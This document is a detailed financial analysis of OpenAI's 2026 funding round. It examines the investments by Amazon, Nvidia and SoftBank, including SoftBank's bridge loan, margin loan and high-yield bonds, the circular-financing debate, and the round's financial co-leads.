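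Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI, all of it in Series C stock that will convert to common stock if OpenAI goes public. Amazon expects a customary lock-up to prevent it from selling for a period after an IPO, 钛媒体 reported.

### Whether only $15 billion was firm

Critics objected in the spring that only $15 billion of Amazon's $50 billion was firm. They were right about what Amazon unconditionally owed after the round closed. If OpenAI had neither met the milestones nor gone public by the end of 2028, Amazon could have kept the other $35 billion. Without that money, OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would have been $817 billion.

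In its first-quarter report, Amazon listed $569 billion in main contractual commitments, such as debts, leases and unconditional purchases. None of the categories, as Amazon described them, covers the $35 billion for OpenAI. Elsewhere in the report, however, Amazon counted future funding commitments in its maximum possible loss on investments such as those in OpenAI and Anthropic.

The $35 billion was more than a statement of intent. OpenAI had a signed contract at a fixed price, a guarantee from a parent company with ample cash, and the right to ask a court to enforce the contract. It could also trigger the payment by going public, provided that it met the closing conditions. Amazon's money was least certain if OpenAI ran into financial trouble, when it would need the money most, because a company in trouble may find it hard to list its shares and could also miss a technical or financial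 milestone as part of the same trouble.

Amazon decided to pay in full more than two years before the deadline, so any predictions that the money would never arrive were wrong. The payment does not show that the $35 billion was a firm commitment in March, because all the available evidence indicates that Amazon could still have chosen not to pay it in July.

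## Nvidia's $30 billion and OpenAI's purchases of its chips

Nvidia promised OpenAI $30 billion in February 2026, about a quarter of the round. The two companies had discussed a much larger investment five months earlier. Like Amazon, Nvidia is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it.

### The letter of intent of September 2025

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia planned to put as much as $100 billion into OpenAI, paying in stages as the systems came into use. OpenAI expected to have the first gigawatt running in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of data centre systems. Ten gigawatts could power more than 8 million American households, according to RTÉ.

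Nvidia would pay the first $10 billion up front and release the rest gigawatt by gigawatt, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership*. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA and OpenAI Forge $100B Alliance to Power the Next AI Revolution* (2025) added that Nvidia would not receive controlling voting rights.

A letter of intent describes a deal that companies hope to make but does not usually oblige them to make it. OpenAI and Nvidia expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks". The headline of Lichtenberg (2025), *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI*, suggested that the money was already on its way, although the article correctly described the sum as a pledge of up to $100 billion.

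### How the share purchase differed

In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest a fixed $30 billion, at the same $730 billion pre-money valuation as Amazon and SoftBank. OpenAI announced that amount after earlier reports of $20 billion.

| | Letter of intent, September 2025 | Share purchase, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion |
| Computing capacity | At least 10 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |
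| Investment per gigawatt | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Announced link between the two | Nvidia invests as OpenAI deploys each gigawatt | None |

OpenAI did not mention the letter of intent in its February announcement, so it was unclear whether the $30 billion replaced the earlier plan or was the first part of it. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it replaced the plan. On 26 July 2026, Nvidia had $25 billion of outstanding commitments to buy shares in all companies combined (Nvidia, 2026). The rest of the original plan would have been $70 billion, so Nvidia cannot have firmly committed to it by then. The two companies could still agree on further investment.

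### The 5 gigawatts of computing

OpenAI announced alongside the share purchase that it would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) and 2 gigawatts on Vera Rubin systems for training new models. The announcement does not make clear whether the inference capacity would also run on Vera Rubin.

OpenAI mostly gets Nvidia's chips through cloud companies, which buy the systems and charge OpenAI to use them. In February OpenAI was already using Hopper and Blackwell, two older generations of Nvidia chips, through Microsoft, Oracle's cloud business OCI and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company,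 but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in the quarter that started in late July 2026. By November, CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, OCI and the cloud company Nebius were receiving the systems, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's results, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Three of these companies already ran Nvidia systems for OpenAI, but it is not clear from the shipments how much of the new capacity OpenAI has.

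### When Nvidia paid

Nvidia combines its stakes in private companies in its accounts, so the payment dates have to be inferred from totals.

Nvidia almost certainly had not recorded its full $30 billion investment in OpenAI by 26 April 2026, nearly four weeks after the round closed. In the quarter that ended that day, it made net additions of $17.9 billion to its private holdings. It sold $7.2 billion of shares in the half-year that included that quarter. Even if all of those were private holdings sold by 26 April, its purchases in the quarter would have come to only about $25 billion.

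Nvidia added another $13.1 billion in the following quarter, bringing the half-year total to $31.0 billion. If that included the full $30 billion for OpenAI, only $1 billion would be left for all other private companies combined. Since Nvidia was also investing in other AI developers and in companies that finance data centres, it probably still owed OpenAI part of the money at the end of July.

That part would belong to Nvidia's $25 billion of outstanding commitments, of which $18 billion was due by the end of January 2027. Nvidia described these commitments as "subject to certain contingencies" but did not specify the contingencies or name the companies. Some of the $30 billion may therefore have been conditional, but no published contract like Amazon's confirms it.

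Nvidia may have paid on SoftBank's timetable, with $10 billion each in the spring, July and October. Its additions in each of the first two quarters were large enough to include a $10 billion payment. For the third quarter, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives a nine-month total $15.7 billion above the $42.4 billion Nvidia had spent on shares by late July, which would also be enough. Many other timetables would fit these numbers too.

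Nvidia could easily afford the investment. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in the half-year. It spent $39.0 billion buying back its own shares, almost as much as it spent on other companies' shares. In June it also borrowed $25 billion for general purposes.

### How Nvidia values the stake

Nvidia records a stake in a private company at the price it paid. It changes that figure if the stake loses value (an impairment) or if the company sells identical or similar shares at a different price. For example, if Nvidia had paid the full $30 billion and OpenAI then sold similar shares for 20% more, Nvidia would raise the stake to $36 billion and add $6 billion to its pre-tax profit without receiving any cash. The recorded value can stay the same between such sales even if investors' opinion of OpenAI has changed.

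Nvidia recorded $7.5 billion of these paper gains on private companies in the half-year, part of a total gain of $23.7 billion on all its shareholdings. If OpenAI goes public, Nvidia will value the stake at the market price, so changes in OpenAI's share price will affect Nvidia's reported profit every quarter.

### Whether Nvidia paid in computing

OpenAI announced Nvidia's $30 billion investment separately from the computing capacity, and counted the $30 billion as capital. This is evidence against some press accounts, which described the investment as "largely compute", meaning that OpenAI would receive the use of chips instead of money.

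Nvidia's accounts also suggest that it paid cash. It spent $42.4 billion in cash on shares in the first half of its financial year, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. This is more than the $31.0 billion it added to its private holdings, so cash could have covered all of those additions without any payment in computing. If Nvidia had received OpenAI shares in exchange for systems it had yet to deliver, it would also have had to record those systems as deferred revenue, a liability. Its deferred revenue from all customers was only $6.4 billion on 26 July, before production shipments of Vera Rubin had begun.

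These totals cover many companies, so a small payment in kind remains possible. The description may have started as a loose way of saying that OpenAI would spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, which is a different and more plausible claim.

### The circular-financing argument

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia pays OpenAI for shares, OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys systems from Nvidia, which reports the sale as revenue. Critics worry that other investors will take this revenue as a sign of strong demand even though Nvidia paid for part of it.

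The share of demand for its own chips that Nvidia could have paid for depends on the price of the 5 gigawatts, which neither company gave in February. OpenAI's new contract with Amazon, at $100 billion for about 2 gigawatts over eight years, suggests a price of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 5 gigawatts would cost OpenAI $250 billion. This would cover buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit as well as chips, so Nvidia would receive only part of it. The table shows how much of Nvidia's sales its investment could pay for, under three assumptions about the part Nvidia receives.

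| Nvidia's sales per gigawatt (assumed) | Nvidia's sales from 5 gigawatts | Share its $30 billion could pay for | Share under the 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 billion | 30% | 50% |
| $30 billion | $150 billion | 20% | 33% |
| $40 billion | $200 billion | 15% | 25% |

Under the middle assumption, OpenAI would need four dollars from other sources for every dollar from Nvidia. OpenAI can also spend the $30 billion outside Nvidia, such as on salaries or Amazon's competing chips.

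A supplier with high profit margins has more reason to make such a deal than these percentages suggest. Nvidia spends about 25% of its revenue on production. If OpenAI spent the whole $30 billion on Nvidia systems, Nvidia would get its money back and would in effect have acquired $30 billion of OpenAI shares for the roughly $7.5 billion it spent making the systems. But if OpenAI or another customer would have bought those systems anyway, the shares cost Nvidia the full $30 billion.

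An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown in AI, which would hurt both the company's chip sales and its shareholdings.

Nvidia added to its exposure to OpenAI in August 2026 by signing a guarantee for a site in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease about 4.25 gigawatts of data centre capacity from the developer SB Energy. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover part of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion, which is three and a half times the size of Nvidia's share purchase. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. The guarantee takes effect in stages, with the first expected in the financial year that begins in early 2028, and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

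If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose the value of its OpenAI shares and a major source of orders, and have to pay whatever it owed under the guarantee. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might not recover the money promptly or in full. Nvidia could try to find another tenant for the site, but this would be harder if OpenAI had failed because of a general fall in demand for AI.

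### Nvidia's and OpenAI's case

Nvidia told shareholders that AI developers and smaller cloud companies have "significant demand" for computing but cannot yet sign long leases or borrow on the terms available to established companies. On this view, Nvidia's investments and guarantees bring forward purchases that these customers will eventually be able to fund on their own.

Nvidia also reported supply constraints in August. If it can sell every system it makes, financing OpenAI affects who gets the systems more than how many it sells. This argument is good for 2026 but weaker for later years, because Nvidia has committed to buy far more from its own suppliers and will need customers for the extra output. Those commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, and to $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer.

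In Nvidia's August results announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang argued that the company no longer depends on a single AI developer. He said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", without naming the lab, and that several were now expanding at once. Having more customers makes Nvidia less dependent on OpenAI, but the circular-financing argument still applies if Nvidia invests in many of them.

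OpenAI made its case in February by reporting that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week and more than 50 million paid for personal subscriptions. These figures are good evidence that people want the product, but weaker evidence that they will pay enough to cover the cost of computing. At the price in the Amazon contract, 5 gigawatts would cost about $31 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in March was running at $24 billion a year.

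Nvidia's total sales limit how much of its revenue could be circular. Its revenue was $177.8 billion in the first half of the financial year and $115.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $294 billion in nine months. In that time it spent $58.1 billion, equal to about 20% of that revenue, on other companies' shares. Even if those companies had spent all of that money on Nvidia's products, about 80% of Nvidia's revenue would have come from other sources. However, a company with Nvidia as a shareholder or guarantor may find it easier to borrow, so Nvidia's support could lead to more orders than it pays for directly.

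### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The most direct evidence would be where OpenAI gets the money it spends on computing. If customers' payments cover a growing share of that spending, demand for its products is supporting the purchases. If the share stays flat while investors and guarantors supply more, the critics' case becomes stronger. To show this, OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts, which it will be required to do if it goes public.

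Nvidia's arrangements with smaller cloud companies could provide another test of demand. Nvidia has promised to pay for computing capacity that these companies cannot sell to anyone else, and had $36 billion of such commitments in July. The commitments shrink when other customers use the capacity or when Nvidia uses it for its own research, so Nvidia would need to report the two uses separately. If other customers took nearly all of the capacity, that would be good evidence that demand is real.

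Another useful comparison is between customers that need Nvidia's financial support and those that do not. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia's sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew 195% from a year earlier. Its figures imply that sales to the largest cloud companies, which can mostly fund their own purchases, grew roughly 70%. Sales grew fastest in the group that includes the customers with the least access to credit, as the critics would expect. But sales to the large cloud companies also grew quickly, which is hard to explain by Nvidia's money alone. The comparison is imperfect because some of the largest companies rent computing to OpenAI, and many businesses in the faster-growing group receive no money from Nvidia.

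### Regulators' inquiries

In its August report, Nvidia disclosed that competition regulators in the US, the UK, China, South Korea and the EU had sent it broad requests for information about its investments in and partnerships with companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that OpenAI and its competitors make. The regulators also asked how Nvidia allocates its supply. The two subjects are related because a supplier that owns part of one customer might favour it when chips are scarce. A request for information is not an accusation, and Nvidia did not name the investments concerned.

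The SEC is separately examining Nvidia's accounting and whether its disclosures misled investors. The Wall Street Journal reported the civil investigation on 17 November 2026, and Nvidia's shares fell 14% three days later when Reuters reported that it covered potential accounting issues (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The investigation is at an early stage and may end without charges.

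Neither Reuters nor the New York Times could establish exactly which accounting issues the SEC was examining. Their reports noted that Nvidia had removed Singapore from its breakdown of revenue by country. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* cautioned that it was unclear whether this change was connected to the investigation. The reports did not link the investigation to Nvidia's investments in its customers.

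## SoftBank's $30 billion, paid in three parts with borrowed money

SoftBank promised OpenAI $30 billion, the same amount as Nvidia, and borrowed the money for all three payments. It was both an anchor investor and a co-lead of the round, but it contributed no extra money as co-lead. Its contribution was still $30 billion when it reported its results in November.

### The agreement with OpenAI

SoftBank's board approved the investment on 20 February 2026, and the two companies signed the contract a week later. The buyer was SoftBank Vision Fund 2, one of SoftBank's funds for investing in technology companies. It was to pay $10 billion on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, at the same price as the other anchor investors.

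Unlike Amazon's $35 billion, SoftBank's payments were scheduled by date, with no conditions beyond what SoftBank Group called "customary closing conditions". The second and third payments could have come earlier if OpenAI had listed its shares, but it did not, and SoftBank made all three on the planned dates.

SoftBank had already invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI. Its main payments were:

- $2.2 billion between September 2024 and March 2025
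- $7.5 billion in April 2025
- $22.5 billion in December 2025

These add up to $32.2 billion. The other $2.4 billion probably includes the shares SoftBank bought from OpenAI's employees in October 2025. IFR put its total at $10.8 billion at the end of that September, so about $1.3 billion of the $2.4 billion came in the last three months of the year.

The new $30 billion brought SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion. SoftBank spent nearly as much in 2026 as on all its earlier purchases combined, but its stake rose only from about 11% to about 13%, because OpenAI's shares had become much more expensive and the round diluted its existing stake.

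SoftBank had paid for the earlier purchases partly by selling other investments, but in 2026 it relied much more on debt. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold shares in the phone company T-Mobile US. In the last quarter of 2025 it raised $6.1 billion from bonds and $6.5 billion from an earlier bridge loan, IFR reported.

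### The $40 billion bridge facility

A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term funding. In early March, SoftBank was seeking a bridge loan of up to $40 billion for about twelve months, which would be its largest borrowing solely in dollars, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks Record Loan of Up to $40 Billion for OpenAI Stake* (2026).

SoftBank signed the bridge loan agreement on 27 March, five days before its first payment to OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) names five lenders: JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and MUFG Bank. Another 21 lenders joined later. SoftBank had to repay the loan in full by 25 March 2027. The loan was unsecured, so if SoftBank defaulted, the lenders would have a claim on the company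 but no right to seize particular assets, such as its OpenAI shares.

SoftBank and its subsidiaries held about $33.5 billion in cash on 31 March, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), but SoftBank was not free to spend all of it on OpenAI. Some of it belonged to subsidiaries with their own needs, and SoftBank's financial policy requires it to keep enough cash to cover at least two years of bond repayments.

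SoftBank borrowed $10 billion from the facility on the day it paid each of the first two tranches, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). By September it had drawn $30 billion in all. SoftBank used bonds to pay for the third tranche, so the last $10 billion from the facility may have gone to general corporate purposes, which the facility also allowed.

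SoftBank began replacing the bridge loan in April, when it sold $1.5 billion and €1.75 billion of bonds. It planned to use the proceeds to redeem older bonds and repay part of the loan, according to Newswav's *SoftBank raises $1.5 billion, 1.75 billion euros with bond sale*.

### The loan secured on OpenAI shares

SoftBank also tried to get a margin loan secured by its OpenAI shares. In a margin loan, the lender can sell the pledged shares if the borrower fails to repay. Lenders usually base the size of the loan on the shares' market price, but OpenAI's shares had no market price.

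In April SoftBank sought a two-year, $10 billion loan backed by its OpenAI stake, with an option to extend for a third year. It offered to pay about 7.88% interest, which is 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for dollar loans, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank wants to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake*. Several lenders objected to the valuation. In May SoftBank cut its target to as little as $6 billion, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank cuts OpenAI-backed margin loan target by 40% to $6bn* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

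In July SoftBank went back to asking for $10 billion instead of $6 billion and added a corporate guarantee, which would let lenders demand the money from SoftBank itself if the pledged shares were worth too little. The lenders agreed in August.

This history is only weak evidence that the banks thought OpenAI's $852 billion valuation was too high. SoftBank's whole stake was worth about $100 billion at the round's price, ten times the loan, but it is unclear how many shares SoftBank pledged. Lenders also had to consider how they would sell a large block of private shares in a crisis, when few buyers might want them. The guarantee moved that risk back to SoftBank. Without it, SoftBank might have been able to hand over the pledged shares and owe nothing more.

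In *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets*, Hoffman (2026) criticised the loan because SoftBank had bought part of the collateral with money from many of the same lenders. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, had earlier borrowed against holdings in Alibaba and Yahoo, but Hoffman noted that those were profitable businesses. The loan also weakened the position of SoftBank's unsecured creditors by giving the margin lenders first claim on the pledged shares.

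### How SoftBank repaid the bridge loan

SoftBank Group announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early. It did not say where the money would come from, but it had arranged or sought several large borrowings in the preceding weeks.

| Borrowing in 2026 | Amount | Annual interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar and euro bonds, April | $1.5 billion and €1.75 billion | 6.375% to 8.5% |
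| Loan secured on OpenAI shares, August | $10 billion | about 7.88% proposed in April |
| Two-year loan, sought in August | $10 billion | SOFR plus about 2.75 points |
| Yen bond for individuals, September | ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) | 4.75% |
| Dollar and euro bonds, September | $11.1 billion | 7.125% to 9.75% |

The secured loan, the two-year loan and the yen bond would together have raised $26.3 billion, close to the $25.9 billion SoftBank repaid, though this may be a coincidence. Outlook Business reported that Mizuho was arranging the two-year loan and that part of it could go towards the bridge loan, but SoftBank had not confirmed the two-year loan. The Next Web's headline, *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*, implied that the two-year loan would also be secured on OpenAI shares, but the article described it only as a loan to fund the stake.

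The yen bond was Japan's largest corporate bond issue, according to *SoftBank Group Corp. Issues Japan's Largest-Ever Corporate Bond* (Seo, 2026). SoftBank sold the seven-year bond to individual investors at its highest interest rate on ordinary corporate bonds in 17 years. Seo warned these investors that repayment depends on the value of assets such as OpenAI and Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls.

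SoftBank sold the September dollar and euro bonds in time for the third tranche on 1 October, but too late to repay the bridge loan. The sale raised about $1.1 billion more than the $10 billion SoftBank owed OpenAI. 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's November results, confirmed that these bonds paid for the tranche and that SoftBank had repaid the bridge loan and cancelled the whole facility.

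SoftBank therefore no longer has to repay up to $40 billion by March 2027. It still owes much of that money, but to different lenders and with later due dates.

### The September bonds and the record

SoftBank sold five bonds in September:

| Amount | Term | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3½ years | 8.625% |
| $4.5 billion | 5½ years | 9.25% |
| $4.5 billion | 7½ years | 9.75% |
| €500 million | 4 years | 7.125% |
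| €500 million | 6 years | 8% |

At these rates, SoftBank owes about $1 billion in interest each year. The bonds are high-yield, or "junk", and pay more because rating agencies consider the issuer more likely to default than an investment-grade company.

Reuters described the sale as the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record anywhere, in a story published by Gulf Times as *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). According to the data company LSEG, the previous record was $10.9 billion, which the French telecoms company Numericable raised in 2014. SoftBank raised less than 2% more than that, and US consumer prices have risen by more than a third since 2014, so Numericable's sale was larger after adjusting for inflation.

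By late September, SoftBank had issued $14.6 billion of high-yield bonds in 2026, or 63.4% of the total from companies in Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. All the other companies together had issued about $8.5 billion.

SoftBank's borrowing costs had risen quickly. In April it paid 8.25% on five-year dollar bonds, according to SoftBank Group's *Issuance of Foreign Currency-Denominated Senior Notes* (2026). Five months later it paid a percentage point more for a slightly longer term. Borrowing costs had also surged worldwide, which explains some of the increase. But in August Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid 5.2% on a bond maturing in 2033, according to Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026). SoftBank paid 9.75% on a bond maturing in 2034. On $4.5 billion, that is about $205 million a year more than it would pay at Alphabet's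 rate.

### Loan-to-value and credit ratings

SoftBank measures its debt by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its shareholdings. Net debt is what a company owes minus its cash. A company that holds $100 billion of shares and has $20 billion of net debt has an LTV of 20%. If it borrows another $10 billion to buy more shares, its LTV rises to about 27% ($30 billion divided by $110 billion). If it instead borrows nothing and its shares fall to $80 billion, its LTV rises to 25%.

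SoftBank's own policy is to keep its LTV below 25% in normal markets and no higher than 35% in an emergency. It did not change these limits when it agreed to the OpenAI investment.

At the end of December 2025 the ratio was 20.6%, up from 16.5% three months earlier, according to *SoftBank's OpenAI Bet Lifts Quarterly Profit, but Concentration Doubts Persist* (2026). With the same debt, SoftBank's holdings would have had to lose about 18% of their value for the ratio to reach 25%, and about 41% for it to reach 35%. These figures predate the $30 billion investment. The borrowing for that investment raised the ratio, but higher valuations for Arm and OpenAI had the opposite effect.

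A fall of that size is more likely for SoftBank than for an investor with more varied holdings. Mark Chapman of the credit research firm CreditSights calculated in September that Arm and OpenAI made up three quarters of SoftBank's assets. If both fell by 24% and the other assets held their value, the portfolio would lose 18%.

In April S&P rated SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, with a negative outlook, meaning it might lower the rating. Its analyst Makiko Yoshimura was calmer in September, writing that Arm's strong share price had supported SoftBank's credit quality and that the delay to OpenAI's IPO did no immediate harm. This reassurance depends on Arm, whose value is also tied to AI. Satoru Aoyama of the rating agency Fitch said demand for SoftBank's bonds had been a positive surprise.

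Chapman was more worried, calling the risks "material" because SoftBank's assets had become more concentrated and its cash flow was under strain. The rising price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a default, was another sign of concern. In late September, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt for five years cost more than $400,000 a year, up from about $280,000 in June. In mid-October, Reuters reported that the price was 24% higher than in June, which suggests that it had fallen to around $350,000 after the bond sale.

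### How a higher valuation becomes a profit

SoftBank records its OpenAI shares at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for. Unlike Nvidia, it updates the figure every quarter, even if OpenAI has sold no new shares, and reports any change as a profit or loss.

SoftBank's reported gains can be roughly reproduced from its 11% stake and OpenAI's valuation before and after the February agreement.

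| | Employee sale price | February 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion | $730 billion |
| Value of 11% | $55 billion | $80 billion |
| SoftBank's investment by the end of 2025 | $34.6 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Estimated total gain | $20 billion | $46 billion |
| Total gain SoftBank reported | $19.8 billion | $45 billion |

SoftBank reported the $19.8 billion as of the end of December 2025, and the $45 billion comes from The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake*, published in August 2026. The $10 billion tranche of 1 April does not change the estimate, because the shares SoftBank bought with it were worth $10 billion at the new price.

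The gain grew by about $25 billion between the two reports. SoftBank helped create that gain by agreeing to the higher price for new shares, which raised the value of the shares it already owned. Amazon and Nvidia agreed to the same price, so the valuation did not depend on SoftBank alone, but of the three, only SoftBank already had a large stake in OpenAI.

OpenAI's new valuation helped SoftBank earn a net profit of ¥1.83 trillion ($11.6 billion) from January to March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026). This profit is smaller than SoftBank's gain on OpenAI because it also includes SoftBank's other results, costs and taxes.

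None of this gain was cash, so SoftBank could not use it to pay interest. It could still help SoftBank borrow, because a higher value for OpenAI lowers the LTV. In the example above, if the company's $100 billion of shares rose to $125 billion, its LTV would fall from 20% to 16%, and it could borrow more without exceeding a 25% limit. A lower valuation would both cause a reported loss and raise the LTV.

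SoftBank's next large swing in profit was a loss of ¥1.115 trillion ($7.02 billion) in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). This loss had other causes, including $3.7 billion of charges related to power equipment for American data centres and a fall in the value of other holdings, such as the online retailer Coupang. OpenAI's reported share sale at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November came too late to affect that quarter.

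### The case for the bet

Alex Clavel, who runs the SoftBank business that manages the Vision Funds, told Reuters that SoftBank borrowed largely because it did not want to sell assets it expected to keep rising. He considered 9.75% "still very reasonable" given how much OpenAI had already risen in value.

SoftBank paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, so it would break even, before interest, at a valuation of roughly $500 billion. That is about 40% below OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, because SoftBank bought its older shares at lower prices.

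SoftBank's past gains do less to justify its latest $30 billion investment, because it bought these shares at the new, higher price. If it borrowed the money at 9.75% for seven and a half years and also borrowed to pay the interest, its debt would double, and the shares would have to double in value for it to break even.

SoftBank also expects business benefits from the partnership. OpenAI is an investor in SB Energy and one of its customers. SB Energy is the SoftBank data centre company developing the Ohio site that Nvidia has partly guaranteed. SoftBank hopes to list the company, possibly at a valuation of $50 billion.

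Dan Baker, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said the market was pricing in a huge transformation of work by AI. He thought SoftBank's investments would very probably succeed if that happened. Son's large bets on technology companies have paid off before, with Alibaba and Arm, whose valuation has grown fivefold since its 2023 listing.

### The case against it

Son also directed $16 billion to the office-rental company WeWork, which went bankrupt. One former SoftBank employee told IFR that Son's investments involved "very little financial rigour". Son's results with Alibaba and WeWork are weak evidence of how the OpenAI investment will turn out.

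The stronger objection is that SoftBank has become too dependent on one outcome. David Gibson of MST Financial compared its earlier strategy to spreading bets across a roulette table and its current one to choosing red or black, to "either lose everything or gain everything". SoftBank's December loan-to-value ratio suggests that this overstates the danger. Its net debt was about a fifth of the value of its holdings, so the portfolio could lose more than half its value and still be worth more than the debt.

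However, SoftBank could run short of cash long before its debts exceeded its assets. Its OpenAI shares are hard to sell while OpenAI remains private, and Altman has ruled out an IPO in 2026, citing safety concerns about AI. SB Energy has also delayed its listing. If investors lost confidence in AI, Arm's shares and OpenAI's valuation would probably both fall at the same time as listings became harder and new loans more expensive.

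Some investors consider the risk too high. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors recommended betting against SoftBank's shares, and James Athey, a bond fund manager at Marlborough, told Reuters that SoftBank was too "all-in" to be a first choice among high-yield bonds. By 11 November the shares had fallen by more than half from their June peak. Analysts at the bank Macquarie still expected AI's long-term growth and SoftBank's balance sheet to support the company, but SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that falling share prices and rising credit costs made this the wrong time to invest aggressively.

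## The financial investors: Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw, MGX, TPG, T. Rowe Price and others

OpenAI named five financial investors as co-leads of the round alongside SoftBank. They were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures (an arm of the hedge fund group D. E. Shaw), the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, the private equity firm TPG, and accounts advised by the asset manager T. Rowe Price. OpenAI did not publish how much any of the five invested, and no reliable figures appear to have emerged since.

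### What the title of co-lead meant

*OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that in a typical funding round, investors propose terms and a lead investor negotiates the valuation with the company. The lead usually also makes one of the largest investments, which reassures other investors that the price is reasonable.

The five financial co-leads probably had little say over the price. OpenAI had settled it with the anchor investors in February and did not name the five until 24 March. MGX may have had some influence earlier, because Altman met state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi in January, when the valuation was still under discussion.

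OpenAI initially told Bloomberg Law that the five firms would co-lead the additional March financing, then expected to be about $10 billion. A week later it described them and SoftBank as co-leads of the whole round, although Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had supplied 90% of the money. OpenAI has not explained what the five did as co-leads. They may have made the largest investments in March, helped to bring in other investors or negotiated terms other than the price. Stanciuc reported that when OpenAI sought more money in October 2026, it again presented the valuation as fixed and had no lead investor.

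Institutions and Microsoft together supplied between $8 billion and $9.5 billion of the March addition. Even if the five co-leads had supplied all of that, they would have invested an average of $1.9 billion each, enough to buy about 0.2% of OpenAI. The true average must be lower because Microsoft and at least 19 other institutions also took part, though one co-lead could have invested much more than the others.

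By comparison, the investment firm Dragoneer put $2.8 billion into OpenAI in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Investors that year offered about five times as much as OpenAI was raising at that stage, and OpenAI let some early shareholders invest less than they wanted to make room for new ones. The size of an investment therefore depends partly on how much the company lets an investor buy, so it is an unreliable measure of the investor's enthusiasm.

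### The five co-leads

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests money from institutions and wealthy individuals, already held a stake from OpenAI's 2025 round. Venture capital firms usually hope that a few early investments will grow many times over and make up for the ones that fail. OpenAI's post-money valuation of $852 billion leaves less room for such growth. For Andreessen Horowitz to make ten times its money on the shares it bought in March, OpenAI would need to be worth at least $8.5 trillion.

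D. E. Shaw Ventures belongs to a group best known for hedge funds, which are private funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Little is public about its investment beyond its role as co-lead. Fortune did not name it among the investors in the 2025 round, so it may have first bought OpenAI shares in March 2026, but Fortune's list was incomplete.

TPG, a private equity firm, first invested in OpenAI in 2025. Private equity firms raise most of their money from institutions such as pension funds, and commonly use it to buy whole companies or controlling stakes that they later sell. TPG could not do that here because the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and TPG's stake from the March round can only be small.

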